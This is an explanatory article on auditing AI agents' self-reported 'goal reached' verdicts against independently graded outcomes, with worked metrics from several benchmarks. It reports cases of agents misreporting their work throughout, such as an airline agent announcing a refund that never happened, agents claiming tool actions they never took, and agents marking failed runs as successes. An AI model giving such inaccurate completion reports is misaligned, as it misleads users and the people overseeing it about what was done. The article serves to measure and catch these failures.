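# Auditing a language model's own "goal reached" verdicts against correct outcomes

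## What a "goal reached" verdict is

A language model on its own only produces text. To let it act, developers place it inside a program, called the harness, which carries out the actions the model writes down (such as opening a file, running a command or moving a robot's arm) and returns the results to the model for its next step. A model working in such a loop is called an agent. Very often, a language model also determines whether the work is finished, either the one doing the work or another one reading the record of it. The verdict is that model's recorded decision that the goal has or has not been reached.

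A "goal reached" verdict is a statement about the world, so it can be false. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes an airline's agent that tells a customer a $686 refund has gone to their card, while the airline's database has no record of one. Nothing crashes, and the conversation looks resolved, so nobody raises an alarm. An audit compares verdicts with the ground truth, which is the outcome according to a check that does not depend on what the model says. It must establish how often the verdicts are right and whether they add to what an observer would know without them.

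### When a run stops

OpenAI's *Prompting*, a guide to the company's coding agent Codex, describes a basic cycle in which the harness calls the model, performs the file reads, edits and other tool calls in the model's output, and repeats until the task is complete or the user cancels. If the user sets a goal, its text is both the opening instruction and the criterion for completion.

The openJiuwen Team at Huawei (2026), in *openJiuwen*, wrote down the stopping rule for the Goal Mode of its open-source harness. After each round of work *t*, an evaluator examines the information available and returns one of three values, Φ<sub>t</sub> ∈ {continue, complete, blocked}, where "blocked" means that the evaluator sees no way forward. The harness separately keeps a flag *g<sub>t</sub>*, which switches from 0 to 1 once the run has used up a hard limit on attempts, time or resources. The run stops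 at round

*T* = min { *t* : Φ<sub>t</sub> ≠ continue, or *g<sub>t</sub>* = 1 }.

Suppose the limit is 20 rounds. The evaluator returns "complete" at round 6 of one run and "blocked" at round 9 of another, and each run stops there. In a third run, it returns "continue" every time, and the harness stops the run at round 20. Only the first run is certified, meaning that the model's verdict was that the goal had been reached. The second is uncertified because it ended with a "blocked" verdict, and the third because it reached the limit while the verdict was still "continue".

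An audit is possible only if the log distinguishes a "goal reached" verdict from a stop at a limit, because a log that records only "stopped" mixes success with exhaustion. Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, recommends five end states (success, no-op, blocked, stalled, exhausted) and says an error or a spent budget must never count as success. Anthropic's *Define outcomes* makes the same distinction in its result codes, using "satisfied" for work that passes and a different code for a run that reaches its maximum number of iterations.

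### Three kinds of evaluator

The rule does not specify what produces Φ. The acting model, a second model or an executable check can produce it, and a harness may combine them.

The choice began to matter in practice for many programmers in the spring of 2026. *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal* (Willison, 2026) reports that on 30 April OpenAI gave Codex a command that keeps it looping until it evaluates the goal as completed or runs out of its token budget. A command of the same name reached Anthropic's Claude Code on 11 May, according to Inventive HQ, and other coding tools now have one too. Users previously had a chance to check the work after every turn, before typing the next prompt, but a goal command lets them leave. OpenAI's *Follow a goal* tells users that Codex can work for many hours without them and that they should treat it as a background task "you don't need to monitor". If the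 tool declares the goal complete too early, it stops working and also signals to the user that there is nothing left to look at.

In Codex, the model doing the work also evaluates it, and stops when it is confident that it has met the stopping condition. Kiro's */goal, Queue Steering, and enriched /rewind* describes a similar design, in which the model repeatedly implements and checks its own work, for five cycles by default.

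Claude Code uses a second model to decide whether the goal has been reached. According to Anthropic's documentation, the harness sends the goal and the conversation so far to a small, fast model after each turn, and that model returns "not yet met", "met" or "impossible" with a short reason. If the verdict is "not yet met", the acting model starts another turn, guided by that reason. In OpenHands, an agent toolkit, a plain run stops as soon as the agent judges the task done. Under the toolkit's goal command, a judge model searches the transcript for evidence such as file contents, command output and test results, and the loop sends the agent back to work on whatever is missing, up to a fixed number of iterations.

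A second model that judges whether a goal was reached can still depend on the acting model's account of its work. The Claude Code evaluator runs no commands and opens no files. It reads only what the acting model has brought into the conversation, so Anthropic advises users to pick conditions that the agent's own output can demonstrate. The judge in Hermes Agent sees even less. According to Nous Research's *Persistent Goals (/goal)*, it gets the goal, roughly the last four kilobytes of the agent's most recent response, and a list of running background processes. If that response describes work that never happened, the judge has little other information to check it against. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes a grader that scores the output against a written rubric in its own context window, so that the agent's reasoning cannot influence it.

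Sean Brownell of the software company Sprinklr told VentureBeat that the model doing the work is "the worst judge of whether it's done". This is a claim about error rates, and second models also make errors, so testing it for a given system requires comparing both models' verdicts with correct outcomes.

An executable check is a program, typically a test suite that must finish with exit code 0, whose result does not depend on anyone's reading of the record. Claude Code users can attach a script that runs at the end of each turn, and Strands Agents lets developers supply a validator function instead of a plain-language goal. Hermes Agent can use both kinds of evaluator, running shell commands called "quality gates" before the judge. If a gate fails, the harness skips the judge and gives the agent the error output as its next prompt.

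Macedo coded fifty loops from a public catalogue by hand and found that 35 rely mainly on deterministic or rule-based checks, 11 on a model as judge and one on a human. People who publish their loops are probably more careful than average, so the share that rely on deterministic or rule-based checks may well be lower in everyday use. An executable check doesn't guarantee a correct verdict either, because it covers only the part of the goal that somebody wrote a test for. VentureBeat's report on the goal commands describes a code migration whose pipeline looked green although several pieces had never compiled, and the problem took days to catch.

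If the loop uses the same check that supplies the ground truth, the verdict always matches the outcome and there is nothing to audit. A verdict is useful to audit when a model gives it and an outside check, hidden from the model, determines the outcome.

Some log entries look like verdicts but are defaults the harness filled in when the model gave no usable answer. OpenHands enters "not complete" when the judge's reply is unreadable, and Hermes Agent treats a judge that fails to respond as having returned "continue". Both defaults are sensible for a tool that should not quit early.

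### The four combinations of verdict and outcome

Suppose a model controls a household robot that has to turn on a lamp. The lamp ends up on or off, and the model either declares the goal reached or doesn't.

| | The lamp is on | The lamp is off |
|---|---|---|
| The model declares the goal reached | Correct certified run | False success: the robot pressed the wrong switch and the model reported that the job was done |
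| The model makes no such declaration | Missed success: the robot lit the lamp, then went on roaming the house until its steps ran out | Correctly uncertified: the robot never found the switch, and the model did not claim otherwise |

*Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the lamp example. It introduces VIGIL, a benchmark of simulated household tasks that distinguishes the four cases, which it calls verified success, unsupported commitment, post-attainment drift and missed execution. Ordinary benchmarks give a single score for success, so a robot that lit the lamp and wandered off can get the same score as one that never found the switch. In VIGIL, the model InternVL3.5-38B ended 39.9% of its episodes with the required state in place, but it also reported this correctly in only 17.4% of all episodes. Doubao-Seed-1.8 reached the required state about equally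 often (40.4%) and reported it correctly in 37.1% of all episodes.

*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 25 simulated robot-arm tasks, with three attempts at each. A hidden verifier scored the physical result, and the agent was not told the score. GPT-6 Astra, running in OpenAI's Codex harness, claimed success in 57 of its 75 runs. According to the verifier, 54 of those claims were correct and 3 were false successes. Of the 18 runs where the agent did not claim success, one was a missed success, in which it reported failure although the task was done. The other 17 runs failed, and the agent reported failure in 14 of them and made no claim in 3.

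These figures mean little without the base rate, the share of all runs that are correct whatever the verdict. Astra's was 55 in 75, or about 73%. Claude Opus 5, in the benchmark's own reference harness, claimed success 49 times and was right 36 times, which is also about 73%. A run that Opus 5 claimed as a success was therefore about as likely to be correct as an Astra run picked at random. The Opus 5 verdicts were still informative, because only 37 of its 75 runs were correct, and a success claim raised the chance of a correct run from about 49% to about 73%.

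Some verdicts carry no information about the outcome. Advani studied agents on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps where the agent writes "success" or "fail" to a database when it finishes. Two of the four agent designs wrote "success" every time they finished, whatever the outcome, and Advani excluded them because a field that never varies contains no self-assessment. If the tasks were easy, an auditor who measured only the share of these agents' "success" claims that were correct could still get a respectable figure.

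### Runs without a verdict, and runs without an answer

In three of Astra's runs and 70 of Claude Sonnet 5's 75 runs, the agent never said whether it had succeeded. Sonnet 5 hit a budget limit in 69 of those 70. Lyu and colleagues report such cases separately and do not score them as misjudgements, since the harness ended the run before they could observe the agent's final judgement. These runs still count as uncertified because the agent never declared success.

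When a robot arm performs a task, a verifier can inspect the outcome even if the agent never declares the goal reached. When the goal is to answer a question, there may be no outcome to inspect. Suppose a model is searching for the year a certain bridge opened, and its verdict is still "continue" when the budget runs out. It has given no answer to mark. The model may have had the right year in its notes for the last ten rounds, or it may have found nothing, and an ordinary audit cannot distinguish the two cases.

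In forced finalisation, the harness allows a model that has not certified its goal only to give a final answer. The ground-truth check marks that answer like any other, and a correct one counts as a missed success. Without this step, the lower row of the table would be blank for question-answering tasks, and nobody could tell whether the model was right not to declare success.

### What "calibration" means for a yes-or-no verdict

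A forecaster is calibrated if the probabilities they give match how often the events happen. For example, it should rain on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) applied this test to models' judgments of their own answers. It asked models of up to 52 billion parameters whether an answer they had just proposed was true, and recorded the probability they gave to "True". Those probabilities were well calibrated when the prompt included some worked examples, but poorly calibrated without them. Answers rated above 50% were also correct substantially more often than the models' answers overall, by a margin that grew with model size. An audit of verdicts builds directly on this comparison between the answers a model endorses and all its answers.

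A verdict of "complete" doesn't state a probability, so it can't be checked against an observed frequency. The useful comparison is between the share of correct runs among those the model certified and the share among those it did not. The further apart the two shares are, the more informative the verdict is about the outcome. Checking whether the model certifies about as many runs as are correct is a weak test, because the totals can match even when the verdicts are random. If 60 of 100 runs are correct and a model certifies 60 at random, on average only 36 of the certified runs are correct, which is the base rate of 60%, and 24 correct runs go uncertified. Calibration of probabilities has the same weakness, since a model that assigns 60% to every one of these runs is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish correct runs from incorrect ones.

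A false success is not always a sign of overconfidence, because the verdict also depends on the cutoff that turns a degree of confidence into a yes or no. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives each of 100 runs a 70% chance of being correct. With a cutoff of 50%, it marks all 100 as "goal reached", and 30 of them are false successes. With the same confidence but a cutoff of 90%, it marks none as "goal reached", and the 70 correct runs become missed successes.

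Makers of goal commands seldom state the cutoff. OpenAI's "confident" could mean 60% or 99%. Nous Research gives the direction but not the number. It made the Hermes judge deliberately conservative, so that it would declare unfinished work done less often than it would keep finished work going. If a judge like that is right nearly every time it declares success, this is partly because of the strict cutoff, and the uncertified runs will include some finished work.

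## Recording verdicts and establishing the right answer

Comparing a verdict with the ground truth is informative only if neither has influenced the other. To keep them independent, the auditor fixes the success condition before running the model, then stores the model's verdict and the reason the run ended, and grades the outcome last.

### The success condition

In *Done Is Not Correct*, Rodrigues, Rodrigues and G (2026) asked models to write computer-aided design (CAD) code that builds mechanical parts, such as a flange or a stepped shaft. Before running any model, they turned every requirement in their 13 written specifications into checks that a program could make by measuring the finished solid, such as whether a bore's diameter is within tolerance. There were 122 checks in total. Someone who writes the checks after reading the model's answers may let a plausible answer influence what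 counts as correct.

The check must also stay hidden from the model. In one portion of the CAD study, the harness measured each version of the part and gave the model the measurements, but never the tolerance bands or a pass-or-fail result. If the check leaks, the model's verdicts tend to match the ground truth almost perfectly, even on tasks where the model cannot check its work.

The instructions should state everything the check enforces, even if the check itself is hidden from the agent. Lyu and colleagues built their robot tasks on an existing simulator, whose checks sometimes enforced conditions the agent had not been told about. For example, the robot had to open a laptop with one particular arm and put each of two shoes in a particular place in the box. They removed these conditions and tightened a check that could have counted bread still held above a skillet as bread in the skillet.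 The check also has to specify when the goal must be met. Lyu and colleagues score 21 of their 25 tasks on the state at the end of the run, so a robot that lifts a pot and then drops it fails, but a bell only has to be pressed at some point during the run.

Both studies then ran a known solution to every task through the grader. A known solution that fails reveals a bad check before any runs are wasted on it. But a pass is only weak evidence that the check works, because a check that accepts everything would accept the known solution too. *Back to Basics* (2026), a study of web-browsing agents, therefore adds cases that should fail. One is a recording of a person doing the task, cut off just before the last required step. Another is an episode in which nothing happens.

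### A way to say "not reached"

An agent in Lyu and colleagues' benchmark ends its run by calling a function named "done" with a written report and a true-or-false claim of success. It is told to call the function when the task is complete or when it cannot proceed, so reporting failure is as easy as reporting success. If an agent can stop only by declaring the task complete, the auditor cannot tell whether it judged the task complete or was only ending the run.

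A mistake here shows up as a verdict that hardly varies. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes tests on websites altered to trip agents up, for instance with a forged message that a return request had succeeded. Four of the six text-based agents ended 99–100% of their runs with the completion action, and 54–85% of those runs had failed. Verdicts that vary more can still be unreliable. Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 used the action in only about 65% of runs, but 55% and 58% of those runs had failed.

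Chen and colleagues found the same problem with household robots. Some agents reported success without making any progress. They may have misjudged the state of the room or used the report as a default way to end the run, and the benchmark cannot distinguish between these explanations. When the verdict field never varies, as with the AppWorld agents that always wrote "success", there is no second group of runs for comparison and the audit cannot continue.

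### The verdict field

The safest way to record a verdict is in a field with a fixed set of values. In Lyu and colleagues' benchmark, only one of the 322 runs that ended with a "done" call lacked the true-or-false claim. If a model can only reply in text, a strict format works nearly as well. Rodrigues and colleagues accept a claim only when a line of ordinary text begins with DONE, which rules out remarks such as "this is NOT DONE". They record a missing or unreadable confidence value as missing and exclude it from the calibration figures.

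Sometimes the auditor has only old transcripts and must infer the verdict from the agent's closing words. Advani did this for 1,730 failed customer-service conversations with two lists of text patterns, one for claims of completion and one for admissions of failure or hand-offs to a human. A closing message that matched only one list got that list's label. The 361 messages that matched both or neither, about a fifth of the total, counted as ambiguous.

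Labels assigned by pattern matching need checking by hand. A human reader's labels matched the pattern-based ones on 91.5% of 200 conversations, while GPT-5's labels, based on the same definitions, matched the human's on only 83.5%. But the 200 included none of the ambiguous messages and no conversation in which the task succeeded. One of the completion patterns is the phrase "has been", which also matches "your request has been denied". A validation sample should therefore come from all the transcripts, including those the patterns could not classify.

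### Why the run ended

Lyu and colleagues log whether each run ended because the agent stopped it, because it hit a limit on tool calls, simulated time or real time, or because the software crashed. Across their nine combinations of model and harness, 354 of 675 runs ended without a claim. If an auditor recorded all of these as "not reached" verdicts, verdict and outcome would agree in 590 of the 675 runs, or 87%, because 345 of the runs without a claim had failed. In the 321 runs where the agent made a claim, the two agree 245 times, or 76%. The extra 11 points would come from budgets that ran out on hard tasks and would not reflect the agents' judgement.

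Malformed output needs its own entry in the log. In *Energy per Successful Goal*, Panigrahy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) measured the energy agents use per delivered goal. When their harness cannot parse a reply, it restarts the whole goal, up to five more times, and counts the goal as not completed if the retries run out. An empty answer counts as completed but wrong, and answers that the check cannot judge have a separate category. If a log merges these cases, a formatting fault looks like bad judgement. The usual sign of this is a cluster of failures with empty or cut-off final messages.

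Some runs fail for reasons outside the system under test. *Theoria* (2026), which describes a program that checks a model's reasoning and certifies the answers whose reasoning passes, started with 200 exam questions. Nine runs crashed when a login expired and content filters blocked six, so its figures cover the other 185. Excluding such runs is reasonable if the report states how many there were and the exclusion rule does not depend on whether the answer was right. Panigrahy and colleagues apply documented rules of this kind and record each excluded goal with the reason.

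### Grading the outcome

The framework that runs an agent often stores its own success flag, which can be too unreliable to use as the ground truth. Panigrahy and colleagues ran the model Granite 8B on conversations that each required several tool calls. Every goal was recorded as complete, but Granite passed none of the benchmark's checks, which compare the final state of the simulated system with the correct one. The researchers examined six of the goals by hand. The framework had marked all six as solved, but Granite had either written its function calls as ordinary text, so nothing ran, or claimed to have taken an action without calling the tool. Panigrahy and colleagues never use the framework's flag to decide whether an answer is correct.

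Panigrahy and colleagues' own checks made the opposite mistake, rejecting correct answers. An early version of one check rejected two because the model had left out the percent sign. In a blind audit of 31 sampled outputs, a manual judgement agreed with the checks on 28. The other three were correct arithmetic answers followed by a number repeated from the question, and the check took that last number as the answer. Panigrahy and colleagues also regraded their results with two looser checks, which accepted 36 and 146 more goals but did not change which workflow used less energy per success. Regrading like this is an easy way to find out whether a conclusion depends on how strict the grader is.

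Measured accuracy can depend heavily on how strictly answers are graded. Of the 105 answers *Theoria* certified, 96 (91%) were correct under strict matching and all 105 under a more favourable reading. The two language models that graded the answers agreed on 184 of 185 questions, so close agreement between graders does not settle what should count as correct. Human labels do not settle this either. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) took 30 runs that human annotators of an earlier benchmark had labelled successful and found that 8 were failures under its own outcome rules.

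### Auditing the grader

Rodrigues and colleagues audited their own CAD grader for both wrong passes and wrong fails. The original checks passed, for example, an 8 mm plate whose four holes stopped at a depth of 5 mm. After an engineering review, they added checks on hole depth, bolt spacing and other properties, and regraded 519 stored attempts. Eighteen verdicts changed from pass to fail and none from fail to pass. The regraded set contained 48 false successes, counting only parts that built as valid solids. Seventeen of these were among the 18 changed verdicts, so an audit with the original grader would have missed about a third of the false successes.

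Extra checks can hardly turn a fail into a pass, so this exercise was unlikely to find correct parts that the grader had rejected. To look for those, a mechanical engineer scored 81 parts against the specifications without seeing the grader's results. The engineer and the grader agreed on 82.7% of the parts, with a kappa of 0.64. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

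Ten of the 14 disagreements came from one L-shaped bracket, whose specification could mean a base 40 mm or 48 mm deep. Without that task, kappa rose to 0.87. With it included, Rodrigues and colleagues report that they missed the study plan's target of 0.8. That lower kappa is the right one for the tasks as the models received them, though 0.87 better describes the grader when the specification is clear. Both figures rely on a single engineer, who is a co-author but wrote neither the specifications nor the grader.

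The disagreements were also unevenly spread. The engineer overturned 12 of the 31 failing grades on parts that the model had declared done, but only 1 of the 25 on valid parts that it had not declared done. Some of this difference is expected, because the runs that the model declared done contain more correct work for a grader to reject by mistake. An auditor with a few hours of expert time should probably spend them on the runs that the model declared done but the grader failed.

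Several other audits have mostly found graders that reject correct work:

- *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), on agents that rebuild old software, reports 28 defects in its graders. Of these, 24 rejected correct work and 2 accepted incorrect work. In all but one case the researchers had first blamed the model.
- *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) found that 21.7% of the failing grades it audited in WebArena, a set of web tasks, were for acceptable behaviour.
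- In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), the experts who had written the tasks reviewed runs by GPT-6 Astra and helped to uncover 9 wrongly failed runs out of 168.

This pattern arises partly because people tend to recheck a strong model's failures but seldom its passes. Finding wrong answers that pass takes a deliberate search. *Veritas* (2026) used a language model to read a grader's source code and construct wrong answers that might pass, and counted a defect only when such an answer had been run against the real grader. In one case, a check on lists of genes calculated precision over the true genes only, so wrong entries did not lower the score.

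Auditors can also find wrongly rejected answers without having an expert read every run. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* recommends suspecting the grader whenever several independently written solutions agree with each other but not with the grader.

### Correcting precision for grader errors

Precision is the share of certified runs that are correct. A grader that makes mistakes gives an observed precision *q*, which differs from the true precision *p*. Let *s* be the share of right answers that the grader passes and *f* the share of wrong answers that it passes. The passes among the certified runs then consist of right answers that passed and wrong answers that passed:

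*q* = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

Collecting the terms in *p* gives *q* − *f* = (*s* − *f*) × *p*, and therefore

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

Suppose the grader passes 80% of the certified runs, 98% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. The true precision is (0.80 − 0.20) / (0.98 − 0.20), or about 77%. For 1,000 certified runs, the numbers are roughly:

| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
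|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 754 | 15 | 769 |
| Wrong answers | 46 | 185 | 231 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it from the same equation.

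To estimate *s* and *f*, the auditor needs some runs whose true outcome is known, usually from careful grading by hand. The estimates must account for how those runs were chosen. Suppose the auditor checks 100 of the passes in the table and 100 of the fails, and finds that about 6 of the passes and 92 of the fails are wrong answers. Each checked pass represents eight runs and each checked fail only two. With those weights, *f* is 48 in 232, or about 21%, which is close to the true value. Without them, the estimate would be 6 in 98, or about 6%. The samples in the CAD study and *Back to Basics* need the same care because both were drawn according to the graders' results.

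A small sample also leaves *f* uncertain. If the grader passes 10 of 50 wrong answers, the 95% interval for *f* runs from about 11% to 33%, and the corrected precision could be from 72% to 79% even if *q* and *s* are exact. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses simulation to include this uncertainty in the final figure. It redraws the data and both error rates 10,000 times, applies the formula each time, and takes the interval from the spread of the results.

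The correction divides by *s* − *f*, so it works badly when the grader barely separates right answers from wrong ones. With the values above, an error of one point in *q* changes the result by about 1.3 points. With *s* = 0.70 and *f* = 0.50, the same error changes the result by 5 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of this instability, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states that *s* must at least be larger than *f*. If the corrected precision is above 100% or below zero, the estimates are inconsistent with each other.

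A grader may also report no errors because it misses them. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a language-model judge that caught only about a fifth of the kinds of fault present in a company's customer conversations, and argues that a report of zero faults from such a judge does not limit how many there could be. If a grader has a 20% chance of catching each wrong run, independently, it will miss all of ten wrong runs about 11% of the time. The paper also cautions that the grader's error rates must refer to the same unit as the observed rate. For example, a grader's accuracy on single steps cannot be used to correct a figure for whole runs.

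The formula also assumes that the grader's errors do not depend on the verdict, so that *s* and *f* are the same for certified runs as for the runs used to estimate them. If this holds, the same correction applies to the base rate, and grader errors multiply the gap between precision and the base rate by *s* − *f*. In the example, a true gap of 20 points would appear as 15.6.

The assumption will probably fail. A grader that reads the agent's closing message can be swayed by it. Advani found that three language-model judges scored failed conversations with confident closing phrases 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completeness, on a scale from 0 to 1, than those that admitted failure. A grader that never sees the message may still pass more of the wrong answers that a model certifies, because those are likely to be the ones that look right. If the grader passes 20% of wrong answers overall but 40%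 of the certified ones, the true precision in the example is 69%, not 77%. For the same reason, error rates measured on one model's answers may not apply to another's.

The remedy is to estimate *s* and *f* separately for certified and uncertified runs. If the auditor can grade a large enough random sample of the certified runs by hand, the share that is correct estimates precision without correction.

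## Calculating precision, agreement and added information

Once every run has a verdict and a grade, the auditor counts the runs with each of the four combinations of verdict and grade. All the measures of a yes-or-no verdict come from these counts, labelled *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* in the formulas below. The formulas treat the grade as the truth, so any grader error carries over into the results.

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
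|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | *a* | *b* (false successes) | *a* + *b* |
| Uncertified | *c* (missed successes) | *d* | *c* + *d* |
| Total | *a* + *c* | *b* + *d* | *N* |

When the task is to answer a question, *c* and *d* are unknown until forced finalisation supplies the missing answers.

### Two agents on the same tasks

*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) compared two agents on 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer. The stronger agent is a pipeline running on qwen3.7-plus, and the weaker one is UI-TARS, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters. Each agent had up to 100 steps per task, and a run counted as solved if it scored at least 0.99 out of 1.

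The Qwen pipeline solved 290 tasks. It claimed completion in 331 runs, and 64 of those claims were false. The other cells follow by subtraction:

- 331 − 64 = 267 certified runs were correct.
- 290 − 267 = 23 correct runs were uncertified.
- 361 − 290 = 71 runs failed, and 71 − 64 = 7 of those were uncertified.

UI-TARS solved 113 tasks and claimed completion in 214 runs, 118 of them falsely. The same subtractions give 96, 17 and 130.

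| | Qwen pipeline: correct | Qwen pipeline: wrong | UI-TARS: correct | UI-TARS: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 267 | 64 | 96 | 118 |
| Uncertified | 23 | 7 | 17 | 130 |
| Total | 290 | 71 | 113 | 248 |

The standard measures are then:

| Measure | Formula | Qwen pipeline | UI-TARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | (*a* + *c*) / *N* | 290/361 = 80.3% | 113/361 = 31.3% |
| Precision | *a* / (*a* + *b*) | 267/331 = 80.7% | 96/214 = 44.9% |
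| Lift | precision − base rate | 0.3 points | 13.6 points |
| Recall | *a* / (*a* + *c*) | 267/290 = 92.1% | 96/113 = 85.0% |
| False-positive rate | *b* / (*b* + *d*) | 64/71 = 90.1% | 118/248 = 47.6% |
| Coverage | (*a* + *b*) / *N* | 331/361 = 91.7% | 214/361 = 59.3% |
| Raw agreement | (*a* + *d*) / *N* | 274/361 = 75.9% | 226/361 = 62.6% |
| Kappa | (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) | 0.025 | 0.30 |
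| Likelihood ratio | recall / false-positive rate | 1.02 | 1.79 |

The base rate and the precision must use the same pass mark. The 31.3% solve rate for UI-TARS in the table uses the same mark as the 44.9% precision. The 32.1% in Kumar and colleagues' main text uses a looser mark of 0.9.

### Precision and lift

Precision measures how often the work is correct when the agent says it has finished, which is what a user is most likely to ask. It is almost twice as high for the Qwen pipeline (267 of 331 claims correct) as for UI-TARS (96 of 214). But the Qwen pipeline's claims were barely more accurate than a random choice of runs. Because 290 of its 361 runs were correct, 331 runs chosen at random would include about 266 correct ones on average. For UI-TARS, 214 runs chosen at random would include only 67 correct ones on average, compared with the 96 among its claims.

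Lift is precision minus the base rate. Because precision cannot exceed 100%, the maximum lift is 19.7 points for the Qwen pipeline and 68.7 points for UI-TARS.

Lift also shrinks as coverage grows. The base rate is an average of the correct shares among certified and uncertified runs, weighted by how many runs fall in each group, and rearranging that average gives

lift = (1 − coverage) × (correct share of certified runs − correct share of uncertified runs).

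An agent that certifies nearly every run can't have much lift, even if the few it leaves uncertified are all wrong. If all 30 of the Qwen pipeline's uncertified runs had been wrong, its lift would still have been only 7.3 points. An audit should therefore also report the two shares inside the brackets, which are 80.7% and 76.7% for the Qwen pipeline and 44.9% and 11.6% for UI-TARS.

Recall is the share of correct runs that the agent certified. An agent can reach 100% recall by certifying every run, so recall means little without the false-positive rate, which is the share of failed runs that the agent certified. An agent that certifies nothing has a false-positive rate of zero. Coverage measures how often the agent commits to a verdict, which matters to anyone who has to handle the remaining runs, but it doesn't measure whether the verdicts are right.

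### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is the share of runs in which verdict and outcome match. It is 75.9% for the Qwen pipeline and 62.6% for UI-TARS. The Qwen pipeline would have had higher agreement, 80.3%, if it had claimed success in every run.

Kappa removes the agreement expected by chance. For the Qwen pipeline, the calculation is:

1. By chance, a run is both certified and correct with probability 331/361 × 290/361 = 73.7%.
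2. By chance, a run is both uncertified and wrong with probability 30/361 × 71/361 = 1.6%.
3. Chance agreement is the sum, 75.3%.
4. Kappa is (75.9 − 75.3) / (100 − 75.3), or about 0.025.

For UI-TARS, chance agreement is 18.6% + 28.0% = 46.5% (before rounding), and kappa is (62.6 − 46.5) / (100 − 46.5) = 0.30.

Kappa falls when nearly all outcomes are the same, even if agreement is high. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes two examiners who inspected the left eyes of 60 dogs and decided whether each was healthy enough for breeding. They agreed on 53 eyes, or 88%, but kappa was only 0.18, because 52 of the 53 agreements were "yes". When the researchers altered the data so that the agreements split 27 to 26, kappa rose to 0.77. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* gives a case in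 which observed agreement is high and kappa is negative. Kowalska and colleagues also consider the cut-offs for verbal labels of kappa values, such as "fair" or "good", somewhat arbitrary.

So is the Qwen pipeline's kappa low only because it solves most tasks? One way to find out is to keep its recall and false-positive rate and imagine a set of tasks in which half the runs are correct. Agreement would then be ½ × recall + ½ × (1 − false-positive rate), chance agreement would be exactly 50%, and the formula reduces to

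kappa at a 50% base rate = recall − false-positive rate.

This gives 0.02 for the Qwen pipeline and 0.37 for UI-TARS. The high base rate is not what makes the pipeline's kappa low.

Before acting, the Qwen pipeline checks whether the task is possible, and it refused 20 of the 27 impossible tasks. Refusal is the right outcome for these tasks, so the 20 refusals probably make up most of the pipeline's 23 missed successes. If the auditor counts them as correct certified runs, kappa rises to 0.13, but the false-positive rate stays at 90%.

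Six of the pipeline's seven uncertified failures ran out of steps, and a content filter stopped the other. The stage that carries out the task has a tool for declaring failure but never used it in about 9,100 model calls. Its instructions are partly responsible, because they reserve the tool for unrecoverable errors and tell the model not to question the earlier check. In four of the seven impossible tasks that passed that check, the model wrote in its reasoning that the task was impossible and then deferred to the check. The near-zero kappa therefore reflects this harness and prompt as well as the model.

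UI-TARS's kappa may also overstate how well it judges its own runs. Kumar and colleagues count 142 self-declared failures among its 147 uncertified runs, but 147 of its runs also reached the step limit. A run normally stops when the agent claims completion, so most of the self-declared failures are probably runs that reached the limit. In that case, some of the kappa comes from hard tasks using up all the allowed steps.

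### How far a verdict shifts the odds

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. For a Qwen run picked at random, the odds of being correct are 290 to 71, or 4.08. For a certified one they are 267 to 64, or 4.17. The likelihood ratio is the factor between them:

odds after a "goal reached" verdict = odds before × likelihood ratio.

When UI-TARS claims to have reached the goal, the odds of a correct outcome are multiplied by 1.79, from 0.46 to 0.81. For the Qwen pipeline the factor is 1.02, and a factor of 1 would mean that the claim adds no information.

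The absence of a claim also has a likelihood ratio, (1 − recall) / (1 − false-positive rate), which is 0.80 for the Qwen pipeline and 0.29 for UI-TARS. For UI-TARS, the absence of a claim therefore shifts the odds more than a claim does, because it divides them by 3.5, while a claim multiplies them by 1.79.

As *Likelihood ratios*, a guide for doctors, explains, each part of the ratio is calculated within a single column of the table, so the ratio does not depend on the number of correct runs relative to wrong ones. It can therefore be used to compare agents with different base rates. If UI-TARS's likelihood ratio applied to a set of runs with the Qwen pipeline's base rate, the odds that a "goal reached" verdict was correct would be 4.08 × 1.79 = 7.3, which is a precision of 88%.

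That calculation assumes that recall and the false-positive rate stay the same when the tasks change, but they may not. *Diagnostic tests performance indices* (Habibzadeh, 2025) cites a review of 23 meta-analyses in which medical tests gave more false positives where the disease was more common. Kumar and colleagues found that the Qwen pipeline's claims were right 88% of the time in runs of up to ten steps, but only 41% of the time after more than fifty. Longer tasks would probably change recall or the false-positive rate as well as the base rate. A pooled likelihood ratio may also reflect which tasks are easy, even if the model did not check the particular run.

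### A test that is usually wrong but still informative

In *Twin*, Skoutnev, Acharya and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent play 25 puzzle games without telling it the rules or the aim. The agent writes a program that simulates the game, including a function, goal_reached, that returns "true" when a screen fits the agent's hypothesis about what completes a level. Before every action, the harness uses the program to predict the next screen, runs goal_reached on the prediction and logs the result. A result of "true" is a prediction that the next action will complete the level. The audit evaluates each action separately, and only 179 of the 11,557 graded actions completed a level.

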